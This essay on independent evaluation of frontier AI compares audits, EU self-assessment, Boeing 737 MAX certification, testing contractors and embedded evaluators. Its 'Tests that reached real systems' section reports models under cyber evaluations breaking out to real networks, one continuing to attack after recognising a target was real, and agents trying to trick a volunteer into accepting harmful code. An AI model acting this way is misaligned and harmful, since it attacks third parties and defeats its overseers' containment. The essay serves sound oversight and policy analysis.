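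Homewood and colleagues offer three versions of the review, which differ greatly in how much they would reveal.

| Question | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and experts in the relevant subjects |
| What may they see? | Published policies, organisation charts and similar sources | Also internal reports, system documents and staff interviews | Also evidence of daily practice and technical systems |
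| How do they judge? | Against the framework as written | Against a light set of specific controls | Against a full set of specific controls |
| What does the public learn? | That the review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| What if the company has not complied? | No delay | It delays certain actions until it complies in a few key areas | It delays certain actions until it complies in key areas |
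| How often? | Ad hoc | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

A "control" here is a promise written so that someone can check it. If a framework promises to test models "regularly", a control might require a named team to finish a named set of tests by a certain date and file the report. Writing the controls takes judgement, but an accountant could then verify many of them.

The review would give outsiders evidence about promises they currently have to take on trust, and it might inform a company's board. Employees sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have not mentioned to senior management. But they may also censor themselves, especially if managers sit in on the interviews or can identify who said what.

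The minimalist version would do little. A reviewer who reads mainly published policies and organisation charts can describe what the company intends but can hardly verify that anyone tested a model properly, and the company need not delay anything if the testing was inadequate. The other versions are much stronger, but a yearly review is slow for this industry. Anthropic published system cards for new models in June, July and September 2026, so a reviewer who arrived in December would be too late for all of those release decisions. A short check before each major release would help more, at least for the tests that the release depends on.

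A company can also comply easily with a vague promise. Stelling and colleagues gave the twelve frameworks a median score of 18% and found that the wording left companies so much discretion that outsiders would often struggle to tell whether a company had kept its word. Anthropic had already agreed to roughly annual third-party reviews, but these covered only procedure, not substantive outcomes. A favourable review would therefore show that the company had followed its process, but give little evidence of whether its models were safe.

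The law may give such reviews more force. Stelling and colleagues note that California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for violating them, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. The risk of fines gives developers a reason to write vague commitments, unless a regulator also sets minimum contents for the frameworks. Vague commitments could also hamper the external auditors that six firms agreed to hire under the White House accord, if those auditors check only against company policies.

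### Internal control under the EU AI Act

European law already relies on self-assessment for many high-risk AI systems, a category that includes systems used in hiring and the administration of justice. These rules apply to the "provider", the company that puts the system on the market, which may have built it on someone else's model. They are separate from the duties of developers of general-purpose models.

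According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, providers assess themselves in seven of the eight areas of use that the Act lists, through a procedure called internal control that involves no outside assessor. The exception is biometrics, which includes remote identification of people. In that area, a provider may choose internal control only if it has fully applied the official technical standards or common specifications. Otherwise it must go to a notified body, an assessor that the authorities have designated.

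*Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* sets out three steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. The provider then examines the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system complies, and checks that the design process and the plans for monitoring after sale match the documentation. Testing comes before these steps, and the documentation must include the test logs and signed, dated test reports.

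Internal control preserves some of the evidence, but it requires no witness, replication or outside review before the product goes on sale. National authorities can demand the documents afterwards. Skipping these checks is reasonable where errors are visible and reversible and the standards are clear. It is harder to defend for a hiring system, because rejected applicants rarely learn why they were rejected. A provider that built the system on another company's model may also have to rely on what that company tells it.

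The European Union postponed these rules, partly because the standards were late. The requirements will apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. These products follow the assessment procedure in their own sector's law. If that law does not require an outside assessor, a manufacturer does not have to hire one merely because it adds an AI safety component.

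A provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. If a system keeps learning, changes that the provider planned and documented at the start do not require a new assessment. The Commission may extend outside assessment to the seven areas where providers assess themselves. It must first consider how well self-assessment has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity, so a shortage of qualified assessors could keep self-assessment in place even if it works badly.

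### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation goes further, because company employees may exercise the regulator's authority. Under an arrangement called Organization Designation Authorization, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can authorise a manufacturer to run a unit of employees who examine designs and test results and make official findings on the FAA's behalf. The manufacturer pays these employees, while the FAA supervises the unit and can reserve any finding for its own engineers.

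On 8 March 2017 the FAA certified the first 737 MAX by amending an existing certificate. The MAX was the twelfth derivative of the 737, according to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). The MAX had new software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. One MAX crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, each after a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, and 346 people died.

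Congressional investigators blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its management and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", according to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). The report, written by the committee's majority staff, documents several cases in which Boeing employees acting for the FAA did not pass on information that could have made the aircraft safer. BJTonline reports that one of them raised concerns inside the company in 2016 without telling the FAA, and that Boeing did not adequately change the design.

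The Transportation Department's Inspector General found similar weaknesses. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. HSToday reports that the FAA's engineers struggled to combine certification work with supervision, and that the structure of Boeing's unit did not ensure its members were independent enough.

Delegation was one of several causes. Security Management's *U.S. House Committee Releases Report on Boeing's 737 MAX* lists production pressure first among the committee's five themes. Boeing's engineers also let MCAS act on a single sensor's reading. The rules were poor too. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond to such a fault within four seconds, but one of Boeing's own pilots took more than ten in a 2012 simulator test. Boeing did not tell the FAA about the test, and the law did not require it to. If FAA engineers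 had done all the certification work themselves with the same assumption and without that result, they might have approved the same design. The Inspector General found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, and that FAA guidance dealt badly with new technology in existing aircraft.

Delegation contributed to the disaster by making these errors harder to catch. The people best placed to report them depended on Boeing for their pay, and the FAA had too few engineers to find what those people left out. This one case does not show how often delegation fails, since the FAA has certified many other aircraft with the help of company staff.

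The later tests to return the MAX to service show the limits of having an official present. The Senate Commerce Committee's staff concluded that Boeing officials had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how fast pilots reacted to an MCAS failure by coaching the pilots. A pilot who knows what is coming will react sooner, so the measured times could be accurate but a poor guide to how fast an ordinary crew would react. A witness to an AI test should likewise ask what the developer did to prepare the model for it.

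In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but narrowed it. Except for routine tasks, the FAA must review and validate the assumptions about human behaviour behind a critical design feature of a large aircraft before it delegates the decision on whether the feature complies. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that move the controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve new members of the company units. Supervisors who interfere with the members' work face penalties.

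Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021) reported two months later that the FAA still did not oversee these employees thoroughly and was short of engineers. This is weak evidence about the reform, which had barely begun. But a legal duty to review assumptions is of little use if the regulator has too few engineers to do it.

Much of this applies to AI. A developer knows far more about its model than a regulator does, and the European Commission's small evaluation unit could be as stretched as the FAA's engineers were. An employee who writes a safety assessment shortly before a launch has the same divided loyalty as Boeing's representatives. A developer can also describe a model that has new abilities as an update to an old one. The clearest lesson is that a developer should have to hand over every relevant result, including those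 from abandoned tests, and that officials should examine the main assumptions behind its findings before relying on them.

The largest difference between Boeing's testing and AI developers' self-testing is legal. Boeing's representatives used authority that belonged to the FAA, which could have refused the certificate. AI developers in the United States don't need a certificate to release a model, so their testers act only for the company, and a ban on self-testing would not by itself give anyone else the decision to release. Boeing also worked under detailed airworthiness rules, whereas AI testers often have to write their own standards. Regulators kept the MAX out of service for 20 months, but nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are public. Unlike an aircraft, an AI model might also behave better because it has noticed that it is being tested.

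These differences make an AI developer's own tests harder to rely on than Boeing's were. However, outsiders can test a released AI model more easily than they could test a 737 MAX. A university group can run thousands of tests through the model's public interface, while hardly anyone outside the industry could have flown the plane to see what MCAS did.

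## Testing by hired contractors

A contractor tests what the client asks for. If the two disagree about a prompt, a task or a pass mark, the client decides, whereas a third-party evaluator can keep to its own method.

The label given to a testing firm is a poor guide to its role in a test. Irregular is a security firm that builds simulated computer networks for testing AI models' hacking skills. Hamit (2026), in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*, quotes Meta calling it "an independent testing company". Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes it as a third-party partner. But in the tests covered by that post, Anthropic wrote the instructions to the model, while Irregular supplied the machines and at least some of the fictional targets. The tests were still largely Anthropic's, though Irregular had a say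 in their content.

Who hires the contractor also matters. A public body's contractor reports to officials who do not sell the model, but the law limits which decisions those officials can delegate to it. A developer's contractor can do anything the developer could do itself, including recommend a release, but it reports to a company that is planning to launch the model. The developer can also give its contractor an unfiltered model immediately, while a public body must first obtain one from the developer.

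### What public bodies buy

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate a systemic risk, or to check whether the developer complies with the Act if its documents do not settle the question. The Commission may appoint outside experts to do this, including members of its scientific panel, but they must be independent of every company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. The Act also requires the Commission to adopt implementing rules on how it will select and involve the experts.

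The European Commission also buys technical help through ordinary procurement. Its *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender, for technical assistance on AI safety, was worth €9.08 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five of the six lots each cover one kind of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; harmful manipulation; and "sociotechnical" risks, which arise from how people and institutions use AI. The sixth is for software, cloud support and a method for testing AI agents.

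The work is similar across the five risk lots, though its scope varies. Contractors hold workshops with the AI Office to model how harm could occur and to propose thresholds. They write new tests that only the Commission will hold, fit published tests into the same scheme, and draft a standard procedure and a report template. They also brief officials on new models and incidents and, on request, carry out red teaming or uplift studies.

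FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, leads the consortium that won the weapons lot. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI staff, 2026) lists SecureBio and SaferAI as partners and GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp as subcontractors. The consortium's work is to last three years. FAR.AI will also do red teaming as a subcontractor on the manipulation lot. Technopolis Group, a consultancy that earlier helped the AI Office prepare its code of practice, won the sociotechnical work with the research organisation TNO and others. That project runs to the end of 2028.

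The average lot is worth about €1.5 million, or roughly €500,000 a year over three years. This can pay for workshops, written tests and regular briefings. A trial as large as Active Site's could use up much of that budget.

The Commission keeps the power to decide whether a developer has complied and whether to seek changes to a model or restrict it. The line between the contractor's work and the Commission's decisions is least clear around the thresholds. A contractor who proposes a limit on how much help a model may give with a weapon comes close to making policy, and once a threshold exists, a test score may leave officials little to decide. Under *Meroni*, the Commission would have to adopt the thresholds as its own. It should also be able to defend them without pointing to the contractor's report.

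Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has bought help with almost every part of a test. In September 2024 it hired Pattern Labs, which later renamed itself Irregular. The contract was worth £459,875, according to a notice on Contracts Finder (2024), a British procurement site. The firm's job was to find new attacks on AI systems and defences against them, and to write tasks that a model should refuse. PublicTechnology reports that the firm had to agree the scope with the institute's researchers in the first month, present its own plan for finding attacks, and then meet a researcher every week for feedback.

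Another Contracts Finder notice (2024) describes a £459,000 contract with the same firm, for the same dates, that covers more of the design. Pattern Labs was to write sets of questions for the most important capabilities and justify the claim that these sets were robust and comprehensive. A client that relies only on the designer's justification may miss a gap in the design, so it should ask someone else to review the questions.

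For chemistry and biology, the institute planned to give the contractor more direction. Stotles' *AISI ChemBio*, an entry in a public contracts database, lists questions, grading rubrics, expert performance to compare with the model's, and expert grading, with "detailed guidance" from the institute on each. Stotles' *aisi dsit offensive cyber capability and agent safeguards measurement* records £440,000 for Grey Swan to build unpublished hacking exercises and tests of how easily attackers can bypass an agent's safeguards.

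The institute has also paid others to arrange tests. According to Contracts Finder (2025), it gave the firm Smarter Society £2.3 million to run a fund for outside evaluations because it wanted to increase the number of these evaluations "massively". In July 2025 it chose Rethink Priorities UK from 18 bidders as a research and evaluation partner on hacking and autonomy. Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) values the contract at £5 million.

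In the contracts whose terms are clearest, the institute kept control of the requirements and used the work to inform its own conclusions. British law gives it no power to make release decisions. But a client's control also depends on being able to hire another contractor. A Find a Tender notice records a contract that Pattern Labs received without competition, on the ground that no other firm could supply the service, and a client in that position cannot credibly threaten to replace its contractor.

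In the United States, SecureBio (2026) had a contract to develop biological threat evaluations for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation before it won its European work. Earlier, in February 2025, Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, announced that the American institute had chosen it as its first outside evaluator. The two would develop tests together. Developers could volunteer to have Scale run the tests, and they would decide whether to share the results with the government and what to do with their models. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale and hired its chief executive, so Scale could hardly test models from Meta or its rivals as a disinterested outsider.

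### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026, models under test repeatedly acted on real computer systems outside the test. The July attack on Hugging Face began in an evaluation that OpenAI ran itself. Other cases arose in an environment that Irregular supplied, and Britain's AISI describes one from its own tests in its *Incident Report* (2026).

| Who ran the test | How the models reached the internet | Who set up the environment | Who accepted responsibility | Main account |
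|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | They broke out through an unknown software flaw | OpenAI | OpenAI disclosed the breakout as its own models' doing | Hamit; Anthropic |
| Irregular, with or for four developers | Someone had left a connection open by mistake | Irregular supplied the machines, and Anthropic wrote the prompt for its own models | Anthropic took on the fixes as if it alone were responsible, while Meta blamed Irregular | Anthropic; Hamit |
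| The UK institute | The institute had given them access on purpose | The institute | The institute accepted that its design choices contributed | AISI |

Anthropic found its cases by searching 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure. In six of them, the earliest in April, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models' task was to find information hidden in a made-up company's network. Anthropic had wrongly told them in the prompt that they had no internet access, so they mistook real systems for part of the exercise. The models used only basic techniques. Anthropic and Irregular did not notice until late July, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic was able to reach had not noticed either.

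Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July. OpenAI disclosed a similar case on 4 August, Meta followed a day later, and Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular traced all four companies' cases to the same issue and had told the developers in late July. The warning therefore seems to have started when one client searched its own records.

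The parties describe the fault differently. Meta called it "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Willison (2026), in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*, quotes OpenAI's more neutral phrase, "a testing-environment misconfiguration". Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and acknowledges that either company could have caught the problem by checking every route to the internet, watching the runs live or reading the logs more thoroughly.

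Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the incidents to "a single evaluation scenario" and denies that the cases were materially separate. Yet Anthropic says its three incidents involved three different fictional scenarios. The two companies may mean different things by "scenario". Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that a shared root cause does not make a single incident. He is right where the victims are concerned, because each affected organisation needed its own warning and repairs.

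The British institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to trick a volunteer into accepting harmful code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused. The institute found no evidence that the actions caused harm.

The institute had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters to measure the models' full ability. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the institute had not told the agents which online actions were forbidden. In some runs, faulty instructions also made it appear that the task had no permitted solution. The activity began on 25 July. General security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

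Nine of the ten runs involved Mythos 5, about one in five of the 43 runs with that model. This rate is hard to apply elsewhere, partly because the runs were not independent, as later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. The institute admits that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk and was too slow to revisit that judgement as models improved.

### How far contractors were to blame

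A developer, a contractor and a public body all lost control of models under test, so a ban on contractors would not have solved the problem. After the first two disclosures, Lowenstein Sandler, another law firm, cautioned that two cases did not establish an industry pattern. By September, five organisations had reported incidents. Even if Irregular's fault is counted only once, there were three separate and different containment failures: OpenAI's barrier was too weak, the barrier in Irregular's environment had an unknown gap, and the institute had deliberately left one side open.

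In each case the testers learned what was happening days or months late. Tim Hudson, president of the software library OpenSSL, objected in Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident* that those responsible "only discover afterwards what the systems have done".

The published figures cannot show whether contractors are more or less careful than other testers, because they come from different kinds of tests. The 6 bad runs out of 141,006 cover a wide range of Anthropic's evaluations, while the 10 out of 122 come from a single hard exercise with open internet access. A fair comparison would need similar models doing similar tasks under each kind of tester.

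Constantin reads the Irregular cases as being about managing a supplier rather than about what models can do. That reading fits the open connection better than it fits what the models did next. The oldest Anthropic model involved, Opus 4.7, recognised in all four of its runs that the system it was attacking was real, and carried on. The newest stopped once it recognised this. Anthropic rightly warns against drawing much from three uncontrolled cases, but the models' behaviour clearly affected how much damage the mistake could do.

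Hiring a contractor added some risks. Anthropic wrote that there was no internet access, but the machines Irregular ran had it, and neither company checked the statement against the machines. One team doing both jobs could have made the same mistake, but would have been more likely to notice it. Sharing a contractor also meant that one fault affected four developers' models, although the contractor could then warn them all and repair the fault once.

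Disclosure was slower too. Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that on 7 August Irregular declined to tell a journalist whether the fault had affected any other clients. According to Constantin, Irregular had already told Google by then, but the public learned of Google's case only six weeks later. Irregular says it waited out of respect for its customers' own processes. Such confidentiality is normal between a firm and its clients, but it doesn't help people whose systems a model has entered.

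### What a testing contract has to settle

The contract should define the scope of the test by naming the model version, the safeguards that will be off, the tasks, and the machines the model may access. One party should be responsible for checking that the prompt matches the environment. Anthropic thinks its models would probably not have gone online if the prompt had said clearly which systems were in scope. Before the first run, the contractor should also show that each task is solvable within that scope. The British institute is adding a similar check because an agent may resort to forbidden methods when a task is nearly impossible.

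**Isolation of the environment.** Internet access should be off unless the client has agreed in writing to a reason for it, and a test that needs certain tools can have access to only those addresses. These limits make the test less realistic, since a real attacker would have the whole internet. Someone who did not build the environment should then try every route out of it. That check would probably have found the open connection at Irregular, but it might have missed the unknown flaw that OpenAI's agents used. For tests of very capable agents, the contract should therefore also require live monitoring that can block actions.

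**Security of the model.** A contractor may test a version of the model that has no filters, so a thief could get a version that customers cannot buy. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, warn that remote testing exposes a model to theft and manipulation, and recommend combining technical, physical and legal protections. They describe a useful compromise, "de facto white-box" access, in which the evaluator can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its parameters. They prefer testing on the developer's premises but consider it infeasible at present.

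If the model stays on the developer's servers and the simulated network is on the contractor's, each company controls part of the test. They then have to specify in the contract who secures the connection between the servers, or each may assume the other has done it.

Either the client or the contractor should be able to halt a run without asking the other, and both should have to agree before it restarts. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts, but a small contractor with a deadline may hesitate to interrupt an important client's test. The client can reduce this hesitation by paying in full for stopped runs.

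The contract should set deadlines for reporting incidents to the client, the affected organisations and any other client that uses the same environment, and it should exempt these reports from its confidentiality clause. The reporting duty should also cover near misses. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of Californian and European incident rules that found no duty to report near misses and no way to combine related incidents that are each too small to report. A contractor that serves several developers might be the first to see a pattern of such small incidents.

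**Liability.** Martin says legal liability for these incidents is an open question. A contract can divide the cost between client and contractor, but it does not bind the organisation whose systems the model entered, which may still sue either of them. It would be sensible for each to pay for damage caused by what it controls. The contractor would cover faults in its machines, and the client would cover the prompt and the decision to switch off safeguards. A firm earning £460,000 from a contract may be unable to pay for serious damage, so the client should require insurance or agree to cover the rest.

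A public body should own the tests it pays for, as the Commission will under its tender, and should forbid the contractor from reusing them for developers, who might train on them. This is a practical concern because Irregular has worked for the British institute and for four developers, even if it has always kept its clients' work apart. The client also needs the full logs so that others can check the contractor's work.

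A developer that owns its contractor's results can also withhold bad ones from the public. The contract could allow the contractor to pass dangerous findings to a public body, but neither party has much reason to ask for such a clause, so a law would probably have to require it.

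## What makes a third-party evaluator independent

A third-party evaluator's ability to keep to its own method and conclusions in practice depends on who selects it, who pays it, who decides what it examines, who controls its access to models, records and staff, and who controls what it publishes.

An evaluator can do well on one of these five questions and badly on another. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, so OpenAI had no fee to withhold when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post announcing the results. By contrast, a university group that tests a released model through its public interface can publish its paper without edits from the developer,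 but it has no more access to the model than any other customer.

How an evaluator is selected and paid affects what it would like to find. Its scope and access limit what it can find, and control over publication limits what everyone else learns. Disclosure helps more with these limits than with the influence of selection and payment. Evaluators can list the records they never saw and mark the passages the company removed, but they can't list the questions they didn't press because they hoped to be invited back.

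### Minimum conditions

Stosz and colleagues (2025) wrote the AEF-1 standard for the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation groups. The standard sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. Roughly, the evaluator must be free of the developer's control, see enough to support its claims, and disclose the terms it worked under.

The standard is voluntary, so an evaluator still needs enough bargaining power to insist on it. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, says in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that it aims to follow the forum's guidelines, but when it worked for Anthropic in autumn 2026, it needed the company's approval to publish.

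A public letter of 18 September 2026 is stricter about money. More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, asked that evaluators be "meaningfully independent" of the companies they examine. At a minimum, they said, frontier AI companies should not own or govern evaluators or have other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on what the evaluators find. The researchers also wanted evaluators to have broad access to models and protection against retaliation. By mid-October the letter had more than 200 signatories, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which relays a Reuters report.

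A ban on payment that depends on findings is easy to satisfy, because hardly any contract would offer a bonus for a clean report. The usual reward for leniency is another contract. Removing that reward requires someone other than the company to choose the evaluator, and the best evidence that this matters comes from outside AI.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, the law required many industrial plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which the researchers worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement on 473 plants.

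The researchers randomly chose about half the plants to carry on as before. For the others, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers revisited a random sample of the plants and repeated the measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (fine solid matter in smoke), when 59% did, and many of their readings were just under the limit. Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. The plants then reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

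Some audit firms worked under both arrangements in the same period and reported more truthfully under the new one. This is strong evidence that the terms of the work, not just the auditors' character, caused the false reports.

The trial cannot show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced all the changes together. Random assignment without repeat checks might have produced honest but careless auditors, since they would have had no incentive to report favorably on a plant or to visit it.

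The result is harder to apply to AI because a discrepancy between the original evaluation and a repeat check would be weaker evidence of misreporting. If an auditor reports 140 units of particulates and an engineer soon measures 300 at the same chimney, the auditor has to explain the difference. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated cheating, so a second honest team might have reached any figure in that range.

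A little algebra shows why this matters. Suppose a lenient finding is worth F to the evaluator in future work, and exposure would cost it L. Someone checks its work with probability q, and a check exposes the leniency with probability d. Leniency then pays whenever

F > q × d × L

Suppose, hypothetically, that F is $100,000, L is $1 million and the regulator checks one assessment in five. If a check exposes 90% of lenient findings, the expected loss from leniency is $180,000, which is more than F, so the evaluator does better by being honest. If a check exposes only 30%, because a lenient judgement looks much like an honest difference of opinion, the expected loss falls to $60,000 and the evaluator does better by being lenient. The regulator would then have to check more than a third of all assessments to make honesty the better choice again. When findings are hard to verify, reducing F by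 no longer letting the company choose and pay the evaluator is therefore more promising than relying on repeat checks alone. Repeat checks would still work well for routine steps, such as confirming that the evaluator ran the tasks it reported.

The comparison is also limited because Gujarat's plants reduced their pollution under a regulator who read the audits and could punish them, whereas in the United States a bad evaluation has no automatic consequence for a model. Gujarat could also match many auditors to hundreds of plants at random, but only a few companies build the most advanced models and only a few groups can evaluate them. Finally, no one has shown that AI evaluators misreport at anything like the rate of the Gujarat auditors, many of whose readings were probably too far from the truth to be simple errors.

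### The pledges of September 2026

Until 2026, evaluators mostly tested models from outside the companies that built them. On 12 September that year, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would do the same. Altman called this "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Amodei wanted evaluators to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence", according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express.

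Six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September and agreed to independent assessments of their safety controls. RBC-Ukraine notes that the accord gives no clear instructions for these assessments. A company can therefore comply with the accord while choosing and paying the assessor and negotiating the scope of the assessment and the assessor's access and right to publish.

Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information,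 not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

The companies have reason to worry about their secrets, because an evaluator who has seen how one developer trains its models could take that knowledge to another, even without meaning to. But a trade secret can also be evidence of risk. How a company rewards its models during training is commercially valuable, and it may also explain why a model learned to cheat.

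Secrecy cannot justify every change, however. According to RBC-Ukraine, OpenAI removed non-public data from the final report on the Hugging Face attack and also altered its structure, tone and emphasis. The investigators said their main conclusions survived. But tone is not confidential, and a reader who sees only the final version cannot judge how alarmed its writers were.

The parties discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would reduce leaks, but it might also weaken independence. An evaluator with a single host has more to lose if that host ends the arrangement, and it cannot compare what it sees there with practice at other companies.

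### Anthropic's evaluators

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the redacted material.

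Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff may speak to METR's six-person team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, with the same exclusions. In return, METR accepts binding confidentiality terms and keeps the team apart from its other work. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the team sees, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. This protects Anthropic's secrets but also means that most of METR cannot check the team's reasoning before publication.

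METR is at the top level of a three-level scheme. Evaluators at the middle level get less access but may also publish without permission, subject to redactions they can challenge. SecureBio is at the bottom level, where evaluators examine a narrow question and need approval to publish. Its task was to review the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards.

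A probation period gives the evaluator a reason to please the company just when it should be critical, although it makes sense for a company that has to trust outsiders with secrets. SecureBio is criticising a report by Anthropic, which decides both whether SecureBio gets more access and whether the public reads the criticism. Even if Anthropic never refuses a report, SecureBio would reasonably wonder how a harsh one might affect its access.

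Accenture, a consulting company, is Anthropic's paid evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published on 18 September, says that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes testing models and their safeguards and assessing the models' alignment. Both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in building evaluation capacity over five years. The post describes access comparable to an employee's, but says there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report. By October, Anthropic described its arrangements with evaluators other than METR as at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

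The objection to Accenture is that it also makes money by helping companies and governments adopt AI. In December 2025 it announced a joint business group with Anthropic to bring Claude to its clients, and planned to train about 30,000 staff for it. A finding that Claude is unsafe could therefore cost Accenture consulting work as well as the evaluation fee. Accenture would struggle to meet the September letter's condition that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies.

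Accenture has staff and money that few non-profit groups can match, and Anthropic argues that Accenture understands how businesses use AI. The arrangement is not exclusive, so Accenture can evaluate other developers and Anthropic can hire other evaluators. Accenture could also keep its consultants apart from Faculty's evaluators to limit the flow of information between them, but both groups would still belong to Accenture, whose profits depend on them.

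Anthropic said it would pay Accenture directly because the work was urgent, but that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* traces this view to the company's published policy framework.

### OpenAI's evaluators

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that the company presented the programme partly as a way to meet its commitments under the White House accord.

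Apollo Research has the most detailed terms, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, including evidence behind their conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Interviews have stricter terms. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it by other means. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal.

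METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which the model learns by trial and reward. METR sets its own priorities within that run and can use saved versions of the model and OpenAI's monitoring records. A second METR assessment, of the monitoring system, had only preliminary agreement in November. Transluce, a research group, will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests to see what they miss.

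Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, and by the definitions used here he is right. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire wants to stay separate, but a company has an unusual reason to please a client that might buy it.

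The terms of three of these evaluators differ most clearly on payment, staff interviews and publication.

| | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selected it | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who pays | METR, under its policy of refusing company money | Anthropic | OpenAI supplies tools and computing power |
| What it examines | Risks, incidents and company practices | Models, alignment and safeguards | Four claims about whether models work against OpenAI |
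| Access | Roughly that of the company's risk assessors | Meant to be comparable to an employee's, with details unsettled | Selected models, training records and monitoring data |
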